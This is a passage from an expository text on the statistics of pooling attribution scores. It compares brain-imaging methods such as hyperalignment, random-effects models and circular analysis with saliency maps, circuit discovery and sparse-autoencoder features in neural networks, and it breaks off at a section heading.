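To align the whole cortex, Haxby and colleagues first register the brains anatomically. They then run the procedure in many small, overlapping patches and combine the results, so that it never mixes distant voxels. If people have not seen the same stimuli, researchers can align patterns of connection instead. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* describes each of 59,412 points on the cortex by how its activity correlates with that of 360 regions, and aligns these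 profiles.

Hyperalignment loses the exact location of effects, because each column of aligned data is a weighted mixture of nearby voxels, with different weights for each person. To say where an effect lies, researchers must project it back onto one person's brain, and the resulting map depends on whose brain they choose. Hyperalignment is therefore better for studying what information brains share than where that information is located.

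### Images that line up and images that do not

Patching scores for attention heads need no registration because a network has the same heads on every prompt, but scores for input positions do need it.

Medical images often line up well enough for pixel averages to make sense. In *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021) flipped wide-angle retinal photographs of right eyes horizontally, which put the optic disc (the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) in about the same place in every picture. Without the flip, the average photograph shows two optic discs, and a pooled attribution map would have the same fault.

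Researchers trained a network to recognise three eye diseases and used GradCAM, a gradient-based attribution method, to make a heat map for each correct diagnosis. They then averaged the maps for each disease, giving more weight to confident predictions. The averaged maps largely agreed with medical knowledge. For glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, importance was concentrated around the optic disc. For retinal detachment, it was highest in the upper outer part of the retina, where detachments are more common.

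The average map for retinal detachment also highlighted a corner of the image that contains no retina. To investigate such findings, Engelmann and colleagues kept only the 5% of the image that ranked lowest in the combined map, all of it outside the retina, and replaced the rest with noise. The network still scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so something outside the eye evidently carried information about the diagnosis. Averaging aligned maps can therefore expose an artefact if it appears in the same place across images.

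In ordinary photographs, artefacts appear in different places from one image to the next. Between 15% and 20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, carry a watermark, and classifiers trained on them have learned to treat it as a sign of a horse. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, point out that averaging saliency maps would hide a watermark whose position varies. They also discuss SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), a 2019 method that clusters similar maps instead of averaging them all, so a rare pattern can form its own small cluster.

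Similarity between maps depends mostly on where the bright pixels are. When Hinns and Martens applied SpRAy to pictures of handwritten digits placed in one of four corners, the maps separated by corner more than by the shape of the digit. This was a toy test, and Hinns and Martens invented a rival method, but the reason for the result applies to any method that compares maps pixel by pixel. Grouping by position helps when an artefact always occupies the same spot.

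### Pooling by what the pixels show

Researchers can also average over everything that shows the same kind of object, wherever it lies, much as a localizer averages over a region wherever it lies in the brain. In *Global Saliency* (2019), Pfau, Young and colleagues did this for the ink marks that doctors draw on skin before a biopsy. A separate network marked the set of ink pixels $A(X)$ in each image $X$, and they averaged the saliency $g$ over those pixels only:

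$$m(X) = \frac{1}{|A(X)|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A(X)} g(X)_{ij}$$

In their 12,563 images, ink appeared on 48% of ordinary moles but on 76% of actinic keratoses, a precancerous skin change. They trained one classifier on these data and another on a selection in which ink was equally common in every class. The average saliency of ink varied less between diagnoses in the second classifier, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

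The link with errors was stronger. As Pfau and colleagues included images with more saliency on the ink, the first classifier became less accurate for most diagnoses but more accurate for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth). We would expect this pattern if the model treated ink as evidence for these two diagnoses.

Averaging saliency maps across images only makes sense if a saliency of 2 means the same thing in each image. Some methods help by making the scores on an image add up to the model's confidence, but Pfau and colleagues found different ranges of saliency even in two models whose confidence did not differ detectably. They recommend rescaling each model's scores or, alternatively, measuring what share of an image's most salient pixels lies on the ink, which does not depend on the scale of the scores.

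Global Saliency also requires the researcher to already suspect ink. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) proposes Segment Attribution Tables, which cover many kinds of object at once. A segmentation model divides each image into named parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The method averages the saliency within each part, takes the absolute value and ranks the parts. It then combines the values or ranks of parts with the same name across images.

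An invented example shows how the methods differ. Of 1,000 horse photographs, 200 have a watermark in one corner, with 50 photographs for each corner. Saliency is 1 at watermark pixels and 0 elsewhere in the corners.

| Way of pooling | Trace of the watermark |
|---|---|
| Average by pixel | 0.05 in each corner |
| Clustering by position | Four clusters of 50 images |
| Average by segment, where present | 1.0, from 200 images |
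| Average by segment, counting absence as 0 | 0.2, from 1,000 images |

The choice between the last two rows matters. In their 2024 paper, Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, then edited one segment at a time and recorded whether the predicted class changed. Removing a watermark changed the class in only 1.2% of all images, so watermarks ranked below trees, grass and fences. Among images where the software detected a watermark, removing it changed the class in 24.5%, the highest rate of any segment.

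For the 2025 tables, Hinns and Martens trained a series of classifiers on pictures of horses and zebras, adding watermarks in random corners of a larger share of the zebra pictures each time. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one, but accuracy barely differed between test images with and without watermarks until the share exceeded 25%.

The conditions were favourable, however, because every image used for the tables had a watermark, and the researchers had included "watermark" among the twelve parts they told the segmentation model to find. The objection to localizers applies here too, since an unnamed artefact would not have had a row in the tables. Clustering needs no such list, so it can serve as an independent check, as it does for the language network.

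### Matching tokens by role

Prompts of different lengths pose the same problem in one dimension. If "Black Plague" replaces "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", every later token shifts position. Most automatic methods for finding circuits avoid this problem by summing each edge's scores over all positions, which gives one score per edge for each prompt.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with summing an edge's scores over positions. Positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel within a single prompt, even before averaging over prompts. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured both problems on GPT-2 small, using prompts that require choosing the correct one of two names. Summing absolute scores, which cannot cancel,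 changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%. By comparison, rankings by one method on different subsets of the data differed by only about 4%. Replacing the sum over positions with the maximum also changed about 17%.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position, including the edges through which attention carries information between positions. If all prompts have the same structure, positions already correspond across them. On such prompts about the year an event ends, circuits that distinguish positions were as faithful as circuits that don't, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

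For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues define a schema, a list of roles such as "subject" or "start year" that covers every prompt from beginning to end. They calculate the scores $g_x$ at the actual token positions of each prompt $x$. An edge $e$ between two roles then receives the sum over all the token-level edges $f_x(e)$ that connect those roles, averaged over the set of prompts $D$:

$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

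"War" and "Black Plague" now contribute to the same place in the pooled map. Attributions can still cancel within a role, but no longer between roles.

Someone has to choose the roles, and that choice affects how faithful the circuits are. Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas, either from the prompts alone or from prompts that marked the tokens the studied model was most sensitive to. From the prompts alone, the language model treated the four digits of the start year as one role. With the marks, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-made schema did, and the circuits became about as faithful as those from human-made schemas. The structure of the text, like anatomy in brain alignment, was a useful first guide, and information about function improved on it.

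A schema also requires the same roles in the same order, so it cannot combine "The war lasted from 1453" with "From 1453, the war lasted". Even when positions match, the mechanisms may differ, since different prompt templates can produce different circuits.

### Matching learned features

The last case resembles the variation between brains most closely. Single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into more interpretable features. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as

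$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i e_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the directions $e_i$ are the features, and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ differ from zero for any one token. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Two dictionaries for the same model list their features in arbitrary order, so feature 12 in one has no particular relation to feature 12 in the other.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features at least correspond after reordering. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers training starts from (the seed). They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0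 for a right angle. A feature counted as shared if the vector that detects it and the vector that writes it back both matched the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Dictionaries of about 131,000 features from different runs on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, shared only 30% of their features. For a much smaller model, dictionaries of 32,000 features shared 42%. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so being able to interpret a feature does not show that another run would find it.

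An earlier study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Both findings can be true because the overlap depends on how researchers build the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and in those that encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of fixing the number of active features.

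*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. It counts a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if any feature there points in a similar direction, a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose used. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in no more than 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

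The unstable features mattered less to the model's output. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still harmed activation reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones.

Their explanation is that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Similarly, a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and south-east, because both pairs of axes cover the same plane. Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the space they covered together was similar across dictionaries. In an artificial test with 20 true features lying in one plane, learned features of this kind reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this mechanism can produce instability,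 but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

Hyperalignment rests on the same idea, that several systems can share a space without sharing its axes, and Haxby and colleagues mention artificial networks as a possible application. A pooled attribution score can therefore support a claim about the model when the feature is stable, but describes only one dictionary when it is not. A score for the whole space that unstable features cover would be more likely to survive retraining. Researchers can also make the dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and used them as the starting point for a new dictionary, which reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

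A good match can also be an artefact. One team reported matching features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The Google DeepMind researchers who trained the dictionaries told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the match depended on this.

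## Which inputs a pooled claim covers

When locations match across cases, an average describes the cases that went into it. Whether it also describes other cases depends on how researchers chose the original cases and which sources of variation they counted. Statisticians call a factor such as "person" or "stimulus" a fixed effect if the conclusions cover only the people or stimuli tested, and a random effect if these stand for a wider population. The choice hardly affects the average, but it can greatly change the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

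### Random people, fixed stimuli

Suppose $n$ people each complete $m$ trials. Their true effects vary with variance $P$, and single trials vary around each person's own effect with variance $E$. For a claim about these particular people, only the trial noise matters:

$$SE_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{E}{nm}}$$

For a claim about people in general, the differences between people count too:

$$SE_{\text{random}} = \sqrt{\frac{P}{n} + \frac{E}{nm}}$$

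Extra trials shrink only the term with $E$. If we scan ten people for twice as long, we learn more about those ten but little more about an eleventh.

Since about 2000, fMRI researchers have treated people as a random effect. They usually do this with the t test described earlier, which uses one contrast per person and comes from a 1998 conference abstract by Holmes and Friston. In *Mixed-effects and fMRI studies*, Friston, Stephan and colleagues describe the procedure as widely adopted. Mumford and Nichols surveyed 90 papers for *Simple group fMRI modeling and inference* and found that 92% of group analyses used the simplest version.

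Researchers were slower to recognise that stimuli are also a sample. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for the same paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis supports only the first title, though most researchers would choose the second.

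Westfall and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen fMRI experiments and found that 63 used a sample of stimuli to support a claim about a wider set. They knew of no ordinary fMRI study that had treated both people and stimuli as random.

If everyone sees the same $m$ stimuli, and responses vary between stimuli with variance $S$, the standard error for a claim about new people and new stimuli is

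$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P}{n} + \frac{S}{m} + \frac{E}{nm}}$$

The usual analysis largely misses the term $S/m$. An unusually striking face raises everyone's response, so it does not add to the spread between people. In simple designs, according to Westfall and colleagues, leaving out this variation inflates the test statistic by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{E + mP + nS}{E + mP + S}}$$

With 100 people, 20 stimuli, $P = S = 1$ and $E = 10$, the factor is about 2. Doubling the number of people raises it to 2.7, because the estimated error shrinks while the error from the stimuli stays the same. Using 200 stimuli with the original 100 people reduces it to 1.2.

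Westfall and colleagues reanalysed real data with a model that treats stimuli as random. In one dataset, 111 people had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. Hundreds of studies had reported that the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, responds to such faces. Consistent with those reports, the usual analysis gave a z (the effect divided by its uncertainty) of 26 for faces against shapes. Treating stimuli as random reduced z to 2.8. For angry against fearful faces, z fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance.

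The same happened across the brain. Of 100 regions, 59 had passed a threshold of z = 3 for faces against shapes, but only two still did. For angry against fearful faces, the number fell from 27 to zero. Even the fusiform face area, which had the strongest response to faces in the usual analysis, no longer showed a significant difference. It responded so differently to individual faces that a sample of 20 faces and three shapes could not establish a general preference.

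In most of the datasets, the usual analysis inflated test statistics by 50% to 200%. Some of this inflation may come from presentation order, because many of the experiments showed everyone the stimuli in the same order, and the model cannot separate the effect of a face from the effect of its place in the sequence. The correction changed the confidence in the maps more than their pattern. The rankings of regions before and after the correction correlated at 0.77 on average.

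Another dataset supports the idea that small stimulus sets cause the problem. Its arithmetic problems came from a pool of over 7,000, while nearly everyone got the same six stories. Treating stimuli as random reduced the average z by 4% for arithmetic and 45% for stories. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by using many stimuli and showing different ones to different people. If no two people share a stimulus, the usual analysis is already correct.

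### When the stimulus is a film

Films are an extreme case because many studies use only one. Researchers measure how closely activity in a brain region rises and falls together in two people watching the same film, then ask whether people with similar traits are more synchronised. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* (Leipold, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such findings hold for other films, using three datasets that together include 318 people and 36 films or clips.

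Synchrony was strongest in visual and auditory regions and had a broadly similar layout for most films, but the layout of its links with behaviour differed between films. For each film, Leipold and colleagues mapped where synchrony was higher between people who resembled each other, either in personality or in how they judged unfamiliar objects. The average correlation between the maps for different films was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 in the three datasets. In the dataset with eight films, a study using only the first film would have reported links in the insula and several other regions, while a study using only the second film would have reported none.

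Two noisy maps would correlate weakly even if the true pattern were the same for every film, so these figures may overstate how much the pattern depends on the film. A finding from one film is unreliable either way. Leipold and colleagues treated film as a random effect in this dataset and found a link across films in three of 210 regions, though eight films allow only a rough estimate of how much films vary.

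They also point out that a random effect needs a population. A researcher who plays a few pure tones can say which other tones the result should cover. With films, the population might be animated shorts, sad scenes or stories about friendship, and nothing in the statistical model determines which.

### What a thousand prompts are worth

Prompt templates play the same role in a pooled attribution map as films do in a brain map. Suppose a researcher writes five templates, fills each with 200 different sets of words and averages a component's patching scores over the 1,000 prompts. Assume the true average score varies between templates with variance 1, and the scores within each template also have variance 1.

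If the 1,000 prompts were independent, each score would have a variance of 2, and the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.045$$

But the 200 prompts in a template share whatever is peculiar to it. For a claim about new templates, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.45$$

A pooled score of 0.5 would appear to be 11 standard errors from zero, when the correct figure is 1.1. For this purpose, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as ten prompts, each from a different template.

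More prompts from the same templates hardly help, but more templates do:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.045 |

Templates may differ much less than this, but even small differences affect the standard error. If the variance between templates is only 0.01, the correct standard error for five templates with 200 prompts each is 0.055, while treating the prompts as independent gives 0.032.

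A researcher can treat templates as fixed if the claim covers only the five tested. The standard error in the original example is then 0.032, because only the variation within templates counts. This would suit an audit of a company's form letter whose wording never changes. The numbers in an arithmetic test can also count as fixed if the test includes every pair of single digits, but the sentence that poses the sum still comes from an open-ended set.

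The words that fill the templates' slots are a sample too. If the same ten names appear in every template, a name that the model handles oddly affects all the results, just as a striking face affects every participant who sees it in the scanner. As with faces, the remedy is to use many names, and different ones in different templates.

### How stable a circuit is when the data change

A circuit is a set of edges, so its stability can't be measured in the same way as that of a single score. Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. The three tasks were naming the recipient of a gift in a sentence about two people, choosing a verb that agrees with a noun, and completing a year so that it falls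 after a given start year.

The scores used to select a circuit's edges varied considerably between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching score was typically about half its mean. For the fast gradient-based approximations, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Averaging over inputs reduces this variation, but edges with similar scores can still swap places in the ranking, and a circuit includes only the edges ranked above a cutoff.

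Méloux and colleagues changed the data in three ways. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws from the existing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and replaced prompts with paraphrases.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average over the five combinations tested in all three ways |
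|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.8 means about 89%. The averages in the first column of results aren't directly comparable, because those for bootstrap resampling and new datasets cover eight combinations of model and task, while the one for paraphrases covers only five. The researchers did not paraphrase the verb task, where circuits were relatively stable. On the five combinations that all three averages include, the bootstrap result looks even worse.

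The gap between bootstrap resampling and new datasets is puzzling, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. The conditions probably differed in other ways. On the gift task, the Llama circuits from bootstrap samples did not match the full model on about two thirds of prompts, compared with 15% to 22% for those from new datasets. The low bootstrap figures therefore partly reflect circuits that did not work well.

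Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on the verb task did, with every resample giving the same circuit. The prompts for that task were just "The" and a noun, so this stability applies to a very narrow set of inputs.

Even a broader dataset has this limitation if researchers resample individual prompts. With 200 prompts from each of five templates, almost every resample contains all five in similar proportions, so the result gives little information about a sixth. To estimate the uncertainty about new templates, researchers must resample whole templates, keeping each template's prompts together. Five templates are too few for this to work well.

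### A more stable way to score edges

Part of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement for EAP-IG called CEAP. Both methods add up gradients of the output $M$ with respect to each activation $a$ over $K$ steps from the corrupted to the clean input. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight:

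$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation actually changes during that step:

$$I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\bigl(a^{k+1} - a^k\bigr)$$

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches, and the input $x$ moves from 0 to 1. The first branch has activation $x^2$ and adds the square of that activation to the output. The second has activation $x$ and adds 0.8 times that activation. Patching the first branch would change the output by 1, and patching the second by 0.8. With many small steps, CEAP assigns these same values, but EAP-IG gives the first branch only 0.67 and ranks it below the second. Wu and colleagues prove that for additive outputs like this one, CEAP's exact formula always ranks branches by the effect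 of patching them, while the formula behind EAP-IG does not always do so.

For each task, they then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, while matching the full model about as well. Better scoring can therefore make circuits vary less between samples of the same kind of prompt. Circuits also change with other analysis settings, and several circuits may explain the same behaviour.

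### Templates that use different circuits

CEAP did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-task prompts written in several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, and they overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers found template-dependent circuits on all three tasks they tested, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

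One paper concludes that a circuit covering a whole task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This would also make it risky to control a model by changing a task's circuit. In one of the paper's examples, patching in a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones instead.

However, the conclusion depends on how many circuits a model uses. The verb task had several templates but only two clear groups. If a model uses a few circuits for thousands of templates, a random sample of templates will soon include them all. A sample of five templates has a 33% chance of missing a circuit that 20% of templates use, but a sample of 50 has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing it. Sampling would still miss rare circuits, and nobody has a complete list of templates to sample from.

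Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make the claim of one circuit per task true by definition, but an auditor could not tell in advance which prompts the claim covers.

### Why paraphrases can look harmless

The two papers seem to disagree about how much changing the wording changes a circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits stayed fairly similar, with an average Jaccard index of 0.8, while Wu and colleagues found that they could have almost no overlap.

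The results differ mainly because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, while Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt. Suppose half the prompts use edges 1, 2 and 3, and the other half use edges 4, 5 and 6. Circuits for prompts from different halves have a Jaccard index of 0. But every dataset that mixes the halves equally gives a circuit of all six edges, so the index between datasets is 1. Wu and colleagues also found their clearest split on the verb task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

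Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, confirmed that pooling can merge circuits in this way. They mixed equal parts of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes had 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed data had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but 15% of its edges appeared only in the separate circuit for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 28% in both. High faithfulness on a mixed dataset is therefore no evidence of a single mechanism.

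They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in complexity, wording or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and seven in neither. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

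Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. An auditor who wants to know whether a circuit holds for new wording should therefore test its faithfulness on that wording rather than rely on the Jaccard index alone.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before pooling, then finding a circuit for each group, much like the clustering of saliency maps described earlier. They treat the groups as hypotheses and check whether each group's circuit works better on its own prompts than on other groups' prompts.

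### Which differences matter to the model

Researchers cannot tell from the text alone which changes to a prompt will affect the circuit a model uses. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each of many prompts about giving something to one of two people, using 15 wordings with the names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups by wording.

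An auditor who varied only the wording would therefore conclude that GPT-2 small is stable and miss the difference that name order makes. A sample of templates should vary every prompt feature that the claim is supposed to cover, including those that seem trivial to a human reader.

The tracing method that Franco and colleagues used also identifies the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular word. One head in GPT-2 small, which copies the recipient's name to the output, was active whether the recipient came first or second, but it received very different signals in each case. When the recipient came second, earlier heads marked the name as the second item in a pair. When the recipient came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.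 But a patching score pooled across both name orders could be high for this head without showing that it relies on different signals in each.

A circuit's apparent consistency across prompts also depends on the size of its components. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for 1,000 prompts per task and measured the share of each circuit made up of components that recurred in at least half the prompts. The median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. The consistency of the larger components is weak evidence about the task, though, because removing another task's circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. With single neurons, removing the task's own circuit hurt performance far more than removing another task's.

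### Variation between prompts from one template

A circuit can reproduce the model well on one prompt and apparently fail on another from the same template. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and its ideal value of 1. It reached 20 on one prompt but was low for most prompts from the same template. The problem persisted when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause.

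The extreme faithfulness scores come from dividing by the full model's change in output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, which can be very small. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. Changes of 2 and 1.5 differ by more, 0.5, but give an unfaithfulness of only 0.25. Wu and colleagues found that, across templates, prompts that barely affected the model tended to have the worst scores but the smallest actual differences.

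A second cause is that when the model responds weakly to a prompt, the contributions of its most important edges shrink more than those of the minor ones. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then captures a smaller share of the total.

This is a good reason not to reject a circuit because of a few extreme ratios, but not all variation between prompts is harmless. A component like F in the earlier example, which has a large effect on 5% of prompts and none on the rest, varies because the model processes those prompts differently. Reporting the unnormalised difference for each prompt alongside the ratio helps to distinguish the two cases.

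## Selecting and measuring on the same data

Variation between inputs distorts the highest pooled scores most. Researchers usually include a component in a circuit because its average score is high, but the average may be high partly because of which inputs happened to be sampled. If they then report the component's effect on the same inputs, the reported effect includes any such contribution from chance.

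Suppose 10,000 components have no effect at all, and every score is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher scores them on 20 inputs and keeps the ten with the highest averages. Each average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$. When one keeps the top fraction $q$ of many such averages, the survivors have a mean of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

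where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score, $n$ the number of inputs, $z_q$ the point that a fraction $q$ of a standard bell curve exceeds, and $\varphi(z_q)$ the height of the curve there. For ten out of 10,000, the second factor is 3.37, so the ten components average about 0.75. On 20 new inputs, they average about 0.

An ordinary significance test on the original inputs doesn't detect the problem. If the researcher averages the ten components on each input and tests the 20 averages against zero, $t$ is about 10.

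### When reusing data does harm

Neuroscientists call this double dipping, or circular analysis. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues defined it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) as using the same data to select something and then analyse the selection. They consider this harmful only if the result depends on the selection criterion when there is no real effect. Reusing data can therefore bias an effect size, invalidate a test or do no harm.

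An effect size can be biased even when the test behind it is sound. Suppose a researcher tests every voxel, using a threshold strict enough for the number of tests, and then reports the average effect in the voxels that passed. The researcher can still conclude that an effect exists, but its reported size is too large because noise pushed some of the voxels over the threshold.

A second test on the selected data can give too many false positives if it is related to the test used for selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region through the contrast A − D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, then tested A − B within it on the same data. The true difference between A and B was zero, so about 5 in 100 simulations should have been significant at the 5% level, but 20 were.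 Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise raised their response to A, and this noise then counted as evidence that A exceeded B.

Selection does no harm if its criterion is independent of the result. A region that researchers define by anatomy alone is a safe choice. Another option is to select voxels by their total response, A + B, and test the difference, A − B. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, then

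$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A + \hat B,\ \hat A - \hat B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat A) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat B)$$

which is zero only if researchers have measured both conditions equally precisely. With more data for A, the covariance is negative, and the selected voxels make A − B look smaller than it is. In a network, equal numbers of prompts may not be enough. If a neuron's activation varies more across sentences than across lists of invented words, its averages for the two conditions differ in precision even with 100 prompts of each kind.

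Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't remove the bias if the voxels have already been selected using all of it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the data, then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. A researcher can get similarly inflated accuracy by selecting neurons on a full dataset before training a probe, a small classifier that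 reads information out of a network's activations.

### Two surveys of brain imaging

To find out how common the practice was, Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. The faulty analysis was not always essential to a paper's main claim, and the distortion may often have been small, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

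Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with numbers that looked too good. One study of 13 people, for instance, reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain area and distress at being excluded from a game. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response to angry speech. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation one can expect to observe:

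$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Reliability is how closely the results of a measure agree when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. At those values, the expected measured correlation would be only about 0.74 even if the underlying relationship were perfect.

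They searched for articles that correlated brain activity with such traits and found 55, containing 274 significant correlations. Because the methods sections were often unclear, they asked the authors by email how they had chosen their voxels, and received details for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the trait with activity in every voxel, selected voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

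Double dipping can also produce false differences between groups. One of the studies reported that jealousy correlated with insula activity at 0.88 in men but −0.03 in women, and with activity in a region of the temporal lobe at 0.88 in women but −0.07 in men. Vul and colleagues point out that the researchers had chosen the insula for its high correlation in men and the temporal region for its high correlation in women. Choosing regions this way could produce the same pattern from random data.

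### The dispute over the correlations

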